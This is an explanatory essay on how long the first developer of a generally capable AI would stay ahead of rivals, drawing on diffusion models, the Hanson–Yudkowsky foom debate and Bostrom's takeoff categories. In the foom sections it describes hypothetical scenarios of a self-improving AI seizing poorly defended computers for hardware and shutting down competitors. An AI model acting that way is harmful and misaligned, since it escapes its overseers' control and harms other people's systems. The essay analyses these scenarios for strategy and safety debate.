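# Whether rivals can catch up after the first generally capable AI system appears

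## The question and the terms it needs

The catch-up question in AI strategy is how long the first developer to build a generally capable AI system would stay ahead of its rivals. A generally capable system can do most of the intellectual work a skilled person can do. Many people call such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though they have never agreed on a test for it. The length of that lead would affect who controls the technology and whether anyone would have time to slow down and make it safe.

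Suppose a company demonstrates a system that writes software, plans experiments and drafts contracts as well as good professionals do. That company is the leader, the developer with the most capable system. A rival whose best model is about as good as the leader's was six months ago is a follower, and its managers now have to decide what to do. They at least know that such a system can be built, because they have seen one. They could buy more chips, hire away the leader's staff, study the leader's product, or keep to their own plan and expect to match the leader's current system in six months. Their government might help them, or propose to the leader's government that both sides stop. Which of these makes sense depends a good deal on what "six months behind" means.

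### Three measures of a lead

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of two countries considering a pause in AI development, distinguishes three quantities that people often confuse. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the leader's and the follower's best systems at a given moment. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was as capable as the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped.

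Suppose the leader's system scores 160 points on some test and the follower's scores 100. The capability gap is 60 points. If the leader has been gaining 10 points a month, it passed 100 six months ago, so the calendar lag is six months. If the leader now stops improving and the follower, which has also been gaining 10 points a month, keeps up that pace, the follower will draw level in another six months.

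That would be right if the follower earned all its progress alone. But suppose that only 2 of its 10 monthly points come from its own research and the other 8 from diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge to followers by any route, from papers to theft. As the follower closes in on a leader that has stopped, less and less remains to learn from it. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, which in this example is 8 points out of 60, or about 13 percent. After six months the follower is still 19 points short and gaining only 4.5 points a month. It draws level after about twelve months. With own research at speed $a$, a monthly diffusion share $\delta$ and a starting gap $G$, the formula is

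$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

and here it gives ln(5) divided by 0.133, or 12.1 months.

So a follower that relies on the leader is further behind than its lag in months suggests. Its ability to progress alone depends heavily on its compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train, test and run AI. In Gan's fuller model, where research speeds up as models improve, the follower again starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. With as much compute as the leader and the same six-month lag, it needs 4.4 months.

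The measures can move in different directions. Suppose both sides stop improving their models for two years, while their compute keeps doubling every six months. The gap in ability stays the same. The calendar lag grows because time passes. Catch-up time shrinks because a follower that secretly resumed work could use the extra compute to do the missing research faster.

| Time since both sides paused | Capability gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
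|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | unchanged | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | unchanged | 18 months | 8.6 months |
| 24 months | unchanged | 30 months | 5.7 months |

None of these figures is a measurement. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the fuller model, those two numbers fit together only if 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. The steady monthly share is also an assumption, and some kinds of diffusion don't work that way. For example, a thief who copied the leader's finished model would close the whole gap at once.

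### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Making one takes several stages, and a follower's chances of copying the leader differ a lot between them.

It starts with research ideas, such as a change to the network's design or a better mix of training data. These ideas are short enough that someone can publish them, mention them over dinner or take them to a new employer, and a developer that wants to keep them to itself can rely on little except secrecy and contracts.

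Researchers then test the ideas on small models. These experiments use a great deal of compute, and they show researchers which promising ideas fail and which work only at small scale. Outsiders seldom learn about these failures, and competitors can't see them in the finished product.

The next stage is the large training run, in which many thousands of chips work for weeks or months while the model learns to predict the next word of an enormous body of text. Musser (2026) explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a model cannot do this well without picking up considerable knowledge of the world along with the grammar. The run produces the weights, a very long list of learned numbers. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, so a thief who gets them skips every earlier stage. But a follower that learns exactly how the leader arranged the chips in its data centre still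 has to buy its own chips.

Further training turns this predictor of text into something people can use. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, rewards it for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, and teaches it to refuse some requests. Followers can imitate part of the result from outside by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

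Deploying the system makes it available to customers, some of whom may be competitors. They can try to reverse-engineer it, which means working out how the developer made it by studying the system and public information about it. The developer can make this harder by restricting access or by keeping its best model for its own staff. Alternatively, it can release an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, but it cannot then take the model back.

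The stages compete for the same chips. Gan's model divides a developer's compute among serving customers, making models stronger and making them safer. A developer going at full speed puts 50 percent into making models stronger, 5 percent into making them safer and 45 percent into serving customers. These percentages are illustrative, but a leader that sells more of its computing time does earn more money for the next data centre and have less compute for the next model.

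### Which system counts as the first

When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, executives suggested that this could be the moment AGI arrived, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Greg Brockman, the company's president, conceded at the press briefing that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had reached AGI, he said that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did under an agreement with Microsoft. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

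Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. Neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition or a test that Astra had met. No generally accepted test exists, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out a week after the launch. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought it was too early to declare that AGI had been achieved, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026).

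Legg and Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind together but define AGI differently. Legg uses a scale, with "minimal AGI" at the lower end, meaning an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, an account of a December 2025 interview, also describes his proposed test, in which the system must pass all the typical tasks and then teams of people with full access to its workings must search for months without finding a weak point. Hassabis reserves the term AGI for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Kanchwala (2026) described this "Einstein Test" in October 2026 in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis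 Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

The gap between such standards is large compared with a six-month lag. Legg expects "full AGI", which could do things like develop new scientific theories, to come three to six years after the minimal kind. One company could easily reach the lower standard first and another the higher one. Legg's test also takes months, so a close follower might have a comparable system before anyone had confirmed that the leader's passed.

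Wording alone can shift the date given for AGI by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI had already arrived with the first large language models. Musser explains that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and an early language model was general but barely articulate.

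AI abilities also develop unevenly. Sarma and colleagues describe an attempt to score AI against ten domains of human cognition, in which OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 scored 57 percent overall and showed serious deficits in long-term memory. Astra is far stronger, but its results still depend on what the testers measure and how. It scored 97.6 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions, AGI Society lists the same model at 62.7 percent with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. A capability gap is therefore always specific to a test and its conditions, so two developers can each lead on different tests or under different conditions.

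Companies also have systems that the public has not seen. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, announced within days of Astra's launch, came from an internal model more capable than Astra, which only helped to formalise and check the proof. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it reaches widely used products. Followers mostly react to what the leader shows, so they may not start responding until the capability has existed for some time.

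The first generally capable system may not be a single model. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) expect that AGI may come as societies of AI agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any one model. If so, a follower could have models as good as the leader's and still lack the leader's way of organising them.

All this matters more because no company is far ahead. Between November 17 and December 11, 2025, xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major new model, and each briefly claimed top positions on capability tests before the next overtook it. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still share the frontier, and which of them leads can depend on the week and the test.

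### Where the debate began

The argument predates all of these models. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias, largely over whether an AI might improve itself so abruptly that it would leave everyone else far behind. They held a live debate in June 2011, and in 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, collected the exchange in an ebook, according to a history on the forum LessWrong.

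Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book run by KatjaGrace (2014), one reader suggested that the atomic bomb may have given the United States such an advantage in 1945. KatjaGrace found this plausible for the country, but thought that any small group involved in the project would have had a hard time dominating the world that way. "Leader" can mean a company or a country, and a lead that would be decisive for a government might be much less so for a firm.

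The later debate uses two more terms. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop makes progress much faster than before. The loop is no longer purely hypothetical, since OpenAI described one of its February 2026 models as "instrumental in creating itself", though helping with research falls far short of doing all of it.

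There are three main positions on this question. The first is that once rivals know a generally capable system is possible, they will copy what they can, invest heavily and soon catch up. The second is that recursive self-improvement will set off an intelligence explosion, putting the leader too far ahead for copying to help much. The third is that a leader can keep or widen its lead without an intelligence explosion, by using its compute and revenue to get more compute and build better models. It would eventually have what RAND researchers call a decisive economic advantage, a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer catch up.

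## The case that rivals catch up

Several writers have made parts of the case that rivals catch up, but none sets out all of it. Once someone demonstrates a generally capable system, nobody can doubt that it is possible. The prize, and the fear of depending on whoever holds it, draw in money, staff and governments. Some of the leader's method leaks, and rivals work out more of it themselves. It also costs them less to follow than it cost the leader to get there first. And the leader, however good, is only one project among many. On this view, rivals catch up after perhaps a year or two.

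### What a demonstration changes

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, makes much of this case in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay aimed at people who want the United States to beat China to AGI. Branwen argues that after an American success, other countries will know that AGI is possible and will learn more and more about how to build it. They can borrow, steal or imitate the first system, and they have to hurry "before it's too late". Branwen imagines Xi Jinping seeing the American system, realising how badly he has miscalculated and declaring a national emergency.

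Reducing doubt about whether a project will succeed can change an investment decision even if nothing else changes. Suppose a government thinks a generally capable system would be worth $1 trillion to it and cost $200 billion to attempt. If its advisers put the chance of success at 10 percent, the expected return is $100 billion, which is less than the cost. If they see a rival's system working and raise the chance to 60 percent, the expected return rises to $600 billion and the project looks worth attempting.

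A demonstration that AGI is possible would sway only those who had doubted it. The companies at the frontier have been spending for years on the assumption that it is possible, so they would learn little from a demonstration. It would matter more to governments and firms that had stayed out.

Fear of falling behind may lead rivals to spend more than hope of gain does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. If one country races alone, it gets a payoff of 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and a country whose rival is already racing does better by racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the risks of a race reduce the 2 to 1, and they doubt that a country should race even against a rival that is certain to. But a government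 that accepted these payoffs would still race against such a rival, because it would get 1 instead of 0.

Some American institutions already reason this way, even though the United States is ahead. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A government whose rival had just acquired AGI first would presumably feel more urgency. It might also try to slow the leader, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states in that position to consider sabotage and even missile strikes on data centres.

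### How the leader's knowledge gets out

In the 2008 posts reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Robin Hanson expected information about future machine intelligence to stay "leaky enough to limit" innovators' leads over their rivals. He compared this with earlier leads in history. Early humans left chimpanzees behind for good, while the first farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads over their neighbours. Hanson's explanation was that useful innovations could hardly cross from one species to another, whereas people can imitate and talk to each other. He was writing there about computer emulations of human brains, but he later challenged Yudkowsky on AI in general, asking why one AI's innovations wouldn't soon spread to the others and why even an unfriendly AI wouldn't use them to trade instead of going to war.

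Trade spreads innovations even without leaks. A developer that sells access to its best system gives rivals something to study, but if it keeps the system to itself, it gives up revenue that it could have spent on the next one. Hanson also pointed out that when firms need inputs from each other, the winner's suppliers share in its gains.

Yudkowsky replied that AI systems differ too much in design to exchange what they know. Two of them might each form a concept of an apple but represent it differently. Hanson answered that new technologies usually start out in many styles and then converge on a standard one, which makes sharing easier. Hanson has mostly been right on this point, since distillation works even between models with different internal designs.

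In the same post, however, Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture would produce human-level intelligence. Language models have come much closer to this than he expected. But he also said that any successful AI would have to inherit big chunks of what humans have already worked out. Training on the internet's text is one way to do this, and much of that text is available to followers too.

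Carl Shulman, another contributor to the debate, quickly found a weaker point in Hanson's argument. Organisations often keep technical secrets for months, and militaries have kept some for much longer when the people involved believed in the cause. Hanson replied that he had never said secrets are always lost, only that human projects leak far more to each other than humans did to chimpanzees. That is surely true, but a lead could be much shorter than the one humans have over chimpanzees and still last for years.

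Theft of a model's weights could abruptly shorten a developer's lead. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, AI companies stood at about level 2 or 3, and only the top level would reliably keep out a determined state. A state that stole the weights would still need skilled people to run and improve the model.

### Why following costs less

A developer that follows the leader can save money even without stealing anything. Drawing on Brundage and Werner, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI developers get diminishing returns from adding compute and data, which makes advancing the frontier harder than catching up to it.

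Suppose that each further step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last. If the leader used 100 units of compute to reach its present level, its next step will take 1,000, but a follower one step behind needs only 100 to reach the leader's present level. The gap in ability then depends only on the ratio between the two sides' compute. A leader with three times as much compute as the follower is about half a step ahead ($\log_{10} 3 \approx 0.48$), however much they both use.

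Diminishing returns keep the gap between the leader and its rivals small, but they don't close it. They also apply only to compute and data. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the returns to better algorithms may not diminish, particularly if each generation of AI finds more efficient ways to train the next.

Another argument, that followers save money because the leader has already explored the dead ends, is only partly right. A follower that sees a working system learns that at least one approach works, and it can stop funding very different ones. But it may still repeat many of the leader's failed experiments unless it hires someone who remembers them.

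### Why one project may not outrun the rest

All this would help followers very little if the leader suddenly jumped far beyond them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has given the best-known argument that it won't, which Scott Alexander summarises in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano argues that whenever someone can build an impressive thing, someone could probably have built a slightly less impressive but still quite useful version a little earlier. He therefore expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and he expects it to double over a full four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

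This argument is about the pace of progress and bears on rivals indirectly. If there are no great jumps, a rival six months behind has a system like the leader's of six months ago, which could already do most of what the leader's new one can. The rival's own AI is also speeding up its research, so the leader is not accelerating alone.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample is human evolution, in which a fairly small change to an ape's brain eventually led to nuclear weapons and spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, so it left easy improvements unused for a long time. AI companies are looking for such improvements, so if a trivial change could make a product ten times better, one of them would probably have made it already. Christiano is not certain, and told Alexander there was about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

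Smooth progress can also be very quick. Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. If progress were even over that period, a follower six months behind could do about 87 percent of jobs when the leader could do them all. In the model, significantly superhuman AI arrives within a year after AI can do all jobs.

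The last claim is that no single project can produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reports hearing this often, usually from people who cited Christiano. They expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread over many projects and coalitions forming against any front-runner.

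Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked on the AI Futures Project's scenarios, saw a gap in the reasoning. If every project can use all public innovations plus its own secret discoveries, the leader only has to hoard more innovations than any other single project, rather than out-innovate all of them combined, because its rivals can't use each other's secrets either. A project with more innovations to build on also works faster, so its hoard would grow faster too. Kokotajlo put the chance of a single project gaining a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more, even without an abrupt takeoff.

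He later withdrew the central step. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 36 ideas that its closest rival lacks, and the rival gains one idea a month, the lead is three years. If progress becomes ten times faster for everyone, the same 36 ideas give a lead of less than four months, and the leader would need 360 to stay three years ahead.

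Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that started three seconds behind is still three seconds behind at the top. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, representing public research, the lead in seconds shrinks sharply. He concludes that keeping a three-year lead through such an acceleration would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

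That considerably strengthens the case for catching up, but it doesn't fully support the slogan about the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo still thought a corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. With three companies sharing the frontier, one of them could plausibly have a share that large. He also quotes Christiano agreeing that a major world power might plausibly pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, though Christiano had doubts about smaller entities such as companies.

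### Three meanings of "catch up"

Catching up may mean reaching the level the leader demonstrated, drawing level with a leader that is still improving, or overtaking it. The arguments above support these conclusions to very different degrees.

The example of a leader at 160 points and a follower at 100 helps to show why, if the leader now carries on instead of stopping. Gan's assumption about diffusion still works in that case. If the leader gains $g$ points a month, the follower's own research adds $a$, and diffusion closes a share $\delta$ of the gap $G$, then

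$$\frac{dG}{dt} = g - a - \delta G$$

and the gap settles at $(g-a)/\delta$. With the leader gaining 10 points a month and the follower's own research adding 2, that is 8 divided by 0.133, or 60 points, which is exactly where it started.

The follower reaches 160 points after six months. That is half the time it would need if the leader stopped, because a leader that keeps improving keeps providing new things to copy. But by then the leader is at 220. Changing the assumptions gives quite different results:

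| Leader's monthly gain | Follower's own research | Share of gap closed by diffusion each month | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2 points | none | level after 30 months |
| 0 points | 2 points | 13% | level after 12 months |
| 10 points | 2 points | 13% | stays 60 points, or 6 months, behind |
| 10 points | 2 points | 27% | settles 30 points, or 3 months, behind |
| 10 points | 12 points | 13% | level after 12 months, then ahead |

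A follower can reach the first system's level if it keeps making some progress of its own, has enough compute to finish and isn't stopped. Leaks, extra money and the lower cost of following speed this up, but a patient follower could manage without them.

Catching up with a leader that is still advancing is much harder than reaching its old level. In this model, leakage alone is never enough, because the follower runs out of ideas to borrow as the gap closes. The follower's own research has to become at least as fast as the leader's, or the leader has to slow down. Most followers therefore need money and state backing, which were only helpful for reaching the old level.

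A follower can overtake the leader only by doing better research, since nobody can copy a system that doesn't exist yet. The companies that kept overtaking each other in late 2025 all had frontier research programmes. A distant follower that relies mainly on the leader's ideas has no prospect of overtaking it until it builds a programme of its own.

### Whether the remaining gap matters

One objection to the view that rivals will catch up is that the leader may have advanced by the time a follower reaches the leader's old level, which would leave the two no more equal than before.

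People who expect rivals to catch up usually argue that a small gap seldom lets one side dominate the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. If so, a follower only has to stay close enough to make an attack or an ultimatum too risky, and leakage from the leader can keep it that close.

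How closely rivals must follow the leader depends on the speed of progress. Kokotajlo argued that a power with a lead of about 30 years during the industrial era could have conquered the rest of the world. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, a six-month lead would be equivalent to 5 to 50 years of industrial-era progress. Rivals seem able to survive a 5-year gap, but not a 50-year one. Yudkowsky would also object to treating progress as a series of evenly spaced levels, since a small change can push a nuclear pile past the critical point, where it sustains a chain reaction.

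In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Branwen asks advocates of racing what they would do after winning, if the leader has AGI and its rival will have it in a year or so. The leader could hack the rival's AI projects on a massive scale, or seek international approval to bomb them. It could share or license the technology to buy the rival off. Or it could enjoy a year of economic growth above 10 percent before the rival's systems arrive. Branwen suspects that governments would avoid the drastic choices and settle for some easier stopgap, in which case winning would have gained them very little.

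As the challenge shows, the whole case assumes that the leader will let the others catch up. Branwen's precedent is the American nuclear monopoly. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb Moscow immediately, which might in theory have preserved the monopoly, but it was never going to happen. Branwen also rejects the answer that the leader could simply ask its AGIs for a plan, because asking is no use if the only workable plans are ones the leader already refuses to carry out. But a system much more capable than the one first demonstrated might find far less drastic ways of stopping a rival than bombing Moscow, and a year could be long enough to build such a system if AI were doing the research.

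## The case that self-improvement ends the race

Anyone who expects rivals to catch up has to assume that the leader leaves them enough time. The opposing argument is that AI doing AI research would use up that time very quickly. It runs in five steps:

1. An AI system that is good enough at AI research can improve itself or build a better successor.
2. Each improvement makes the next one come sooner.
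3. Most of the gains stay inside the project that made them.
4. The leader therefore advances faster than its rivals can copy it.
5. Rivals who start in earnest only after the demonstration arrive too late to matter.

This argument depends heavily on the gains staying inside one project. If they spread freely, AI could improve explosively everywhere at once without putting any project far ahead.

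### Self-improvement over weeks or hours

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the most extreme version of this case in his 2008 posts. In his collection with Hanson, he predicts a "fast, local increase in capability", which he calls "foom". He expects the increase to take weeks or hours, rather than years or decades, and to happen to one AI, which would end up far smarter than anything else around and could soon deliver technologies that would take humans decades.

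His reasoning starts from an ordinary programming task. A sufficiently capable AI that is asked for a chess program will produce just that. If it is asked for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, it may find one that it can use itself, since it also stores and retrieves memories. It would then start the next task with a better mind. Humans have never been able to improve their own minds this way. They invented farming and science with brains that have stayed much the same for at least ten thousand years.

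Yudkowsky compares the difference to two ways of holding a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same amount every year, so the total grows as $y = mt$. An investor who uses it to buy more bonds earns interest on the interest, so $dy/dt = my$ and the total grows exponentially. Human knowledge and technology have grown roughly exponentially even though human brains haven't changed, so he expects faster than exponential growth once the minds doing the research improve as well.

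He doesn't think self-improvement always accelerates. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, might rewrite itself once, become 50 percent faster and then have nothing left to improve. Eurisko, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat, made some useful changes to its own rules of thumb and then stopped making progress. The outcome depends on how many further improvements each improvement leads to. Similarly, a nuclear chain reaction dies away if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more, but grows if each leads to 1.0006.

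A slowly improving AI could cross that threshold just by getting more hardware, either by renting machines or by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. Our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, while an AI might expand onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. Yudkowsky expects the real explosion when an AI understands AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook, because it could then take over all of its own development.

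He cites evolution as evidence that the improvements wouldn't soon become too hard to find. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size, and there is no sign that natural selection slowed down as it produced human brains. This is some evidence about improvements up to human intelligence, but it tells us much less about improvements beyond that level.

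Hanson doubted that one team could gain so much from improving its own tools. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team used computer tools to build better computer tools and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that the team failed because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky attributed the failure to weak recursion, because better tools did not improve the researchers' own brains.

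Yudkowsky also claimed that a self-improving AI would almost certainly either stall or explode, because progress slow enough for humans to follow would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. In the comments on his post *Hard Takeoff*, one reader objected that $m$ in the bond equation can take any value, so there is no sharp line between slow and fast. Another asked how he could rule out a six-month takeoff if he couldn't make quantitative predictions at all. Yudkowsky replied that he could know that only a narrow range of conditions would produce such a takeoff without being able to predict what would happen instead.

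But the target may be larger than that. Suppose a system takes a year to double its ability, by some measure, for the first time. After ten doublings, it would be about a thousand times as capable by that measure. How long this takes depends on whether research gets easier or harder along the way.

| Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take | The tenth takes |
|---|---|---|
| half as long as the last | 2 years | 17 hours |
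| 90% as long as the last | 6.5 years | 4.6 months |
| as long as the last | 10 years | 1 year |
| 10% longer than the last | 16 years | 2.4 years |

Only the top row looks like Yudkowsky's prediction. The other three fall between a stall and an explosion, and they don't require a finely tuned rate of returns.

His posts can be partly checked, because they describe some paths that AI would be unlikely to take if he is right. He thought it unlikely that programmers with only partial insight would push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability while it remained poor at improving itself, and he granted that this would count against him to some degree. This is roughly what happened with language models. He was more confident that such an AI would not then pass the level of a very smart human and keep improving smoothly, without an explosion. That prediction is still open, because AI systems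 have only recently begun to reach that level in some fields and to do much of the work of building their successors.

### Why the gains might stay in one project

In the technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asks why the most advanced country isn't pulling further and further ahead if knowledge produces more knowledge. He answers, as Hanson does, that knowledge spreads between countries. China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year at the time and Australia's by about 3 percent, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Chimpanzees could not catch up with early humans in this way.

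Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which rivals are left as far behind as chimpanzees are behind humans. He supposes that there are only a few leading projects, that they publish little and that their AIs are too different to use each other's improvements. One project finds an algorithm that sets off self-improvement, and its AI can spread over more and more hardware while still acting as a single mind. If the final burst of improvement is large enough, even a competitor only seven days behind ends up far less capable. The leading AI can then shut its competitors down or restrict their growth.

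If the returns are high enough, most of these conditions hardly matter. Yudkowsky imagines a trick that produces superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it, though even he considers this implausible. A rival would be unlikely to find the same trick in that time. The finder would also have no reason to sell it for a billion dollars, because keeping it secret for five seconds would bring far more.

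When returns are lower, the conditions matter a good deal, and some of them haven't held. AI designs have converged, as Hanson expected, and most developers now use the transformer, a kind of neural network. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that scores the two men's predictions, says Hanson was also right that improvements would carry over from one project to another, since a better transformer helps with speech and images as well as language.

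Yudkowsky also expected algorithms to matter far more than computing power. In 2008 he guessed that an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. In 2012 the makers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, wrote their code for graphics chips so they could make the network much larger, and the deep-learning boom followed. The compute that developers used for training runs doubled about every six months from then until 2020. A project can't improve its AI within hours if the next improvement requires a new data centre.

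Yudkowsky had already conceded part of this in 2013. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their makers shared algorithms. He no longer thought a takeoff spread across many AIs "completely unthinkable", though he still expected a local one. A weaker version of his premise still holds. Companies that all use transformers can keep their training methods secret, so a rival may not know what the leader's improvements are, even if it could use them.

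Yudkowsky also thought one project could outdo everyone else because humans combine their efforts badly. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves while several strong players coordinated and advised them. The world team played far better than its best individual members, but Kasparov won after four months. Thousands of human researchers likewise have to talk, study and repeat each other's work, while an AI can pass on a skill by copying it. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the other side's discussions, which weakens the example considerably. A rival with its own AI researchers would have the same advantage over humans.

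A newer essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that a takeoff could be sharp and local even without recursive self-improvement. Its author expects a different kind of AI to replace language models, and thinks it might take no more than about 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence. A hundred researchers could do that in less than four months. The author admits this belief is unusual. A follower that learned the method could finish just as quickly, so the leader would have to keep the method secret or use its head start to do something decisive.

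### The length of takeoff and the gap between projects

Nick Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage compares how long takeoff lasts, from human-level AI to superintelligence, with how far apart in time the leading projects are. If takeoff is shorter than the gap, the leader finishes before its closest rival has begun, so the argument doesn't require a takeoff of hours. If takeoff is much longer than the gap, several projects go through it together.

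*Superintelligence 6*, from KatjaGrace's reading group on Bostrom's book, gives his three categories of takeoff speed. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. If rivals were a few months behind, a fast takeoff would almost certainly produce a single leading project, and a slow takeoff would probably produce several. A moderate takeoff could have either result.

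Bostrom leaned towards a single winner. He expected progress to accelerate after "crossover", the point at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. A 2020 summary of *Superintelligence* on the blog Productivity Readers quotes him as saying that this acceleration made the leading project more likely to gain a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast".

The reading group's discussion of the chapter showed how much this argument depends on crossover. KatjaGrace observed that before crossover, most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader. Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took most people by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from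 other technologies.

If AI lets the leader do research at ten times the old rate, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old rate.

| Calendar lag | Research at 3 times the old rate | At 10 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3 weeks | 10 weeks | 1.9 years |
| 1 month | 3 months | 10 months | 8.3 years |
| 6 months | 1.5 years | 5 years | 50 years |
| 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | 100 years |

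The gap grows gradually. On the day the leader speeds up tenfold, it is still only six months of ordinary progress ahead. Every month after that, it makes ten months' worth of progress while the follower makes one, so the gap grows by nine months. After one month the gap is 15 months, and after six it is 60. By then the follower is where the leader was when it sped up. If the follower now speeds up in the same way, the gap stops growing at 60 months of ordinary progress, and the follower is still six months behind on the calendar. If it copies the speed-up earlier, the gap stops growing earlier.

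The same table applies to Bostrom's comparison, since each figure is how much progress the leader makes before the follower's own takeoff begins. Suppose that superintelligence would take another 20 years of progress at the old rate after the first generally capable system, and that the follower is six months behind. At ten times the old rate, the leader needs two years to get there, which gives the follower plenty of time to begin its own takeoff. At 100 times the old rate, the leader needs about ten weeks and gets there before the follower's takeoff begins.

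So the argument holds only if the multiplier is large, the lag is long or the distance to superintelligence is short. The multiplier must also apply to everything that slows research, including experiments that take weeks to run and chips that take months to make. How much AI already speeds up research is disputed.

### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

Progress can be gradual and still leave rivals very little time to catch up. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but is still not something you would want to ski down.

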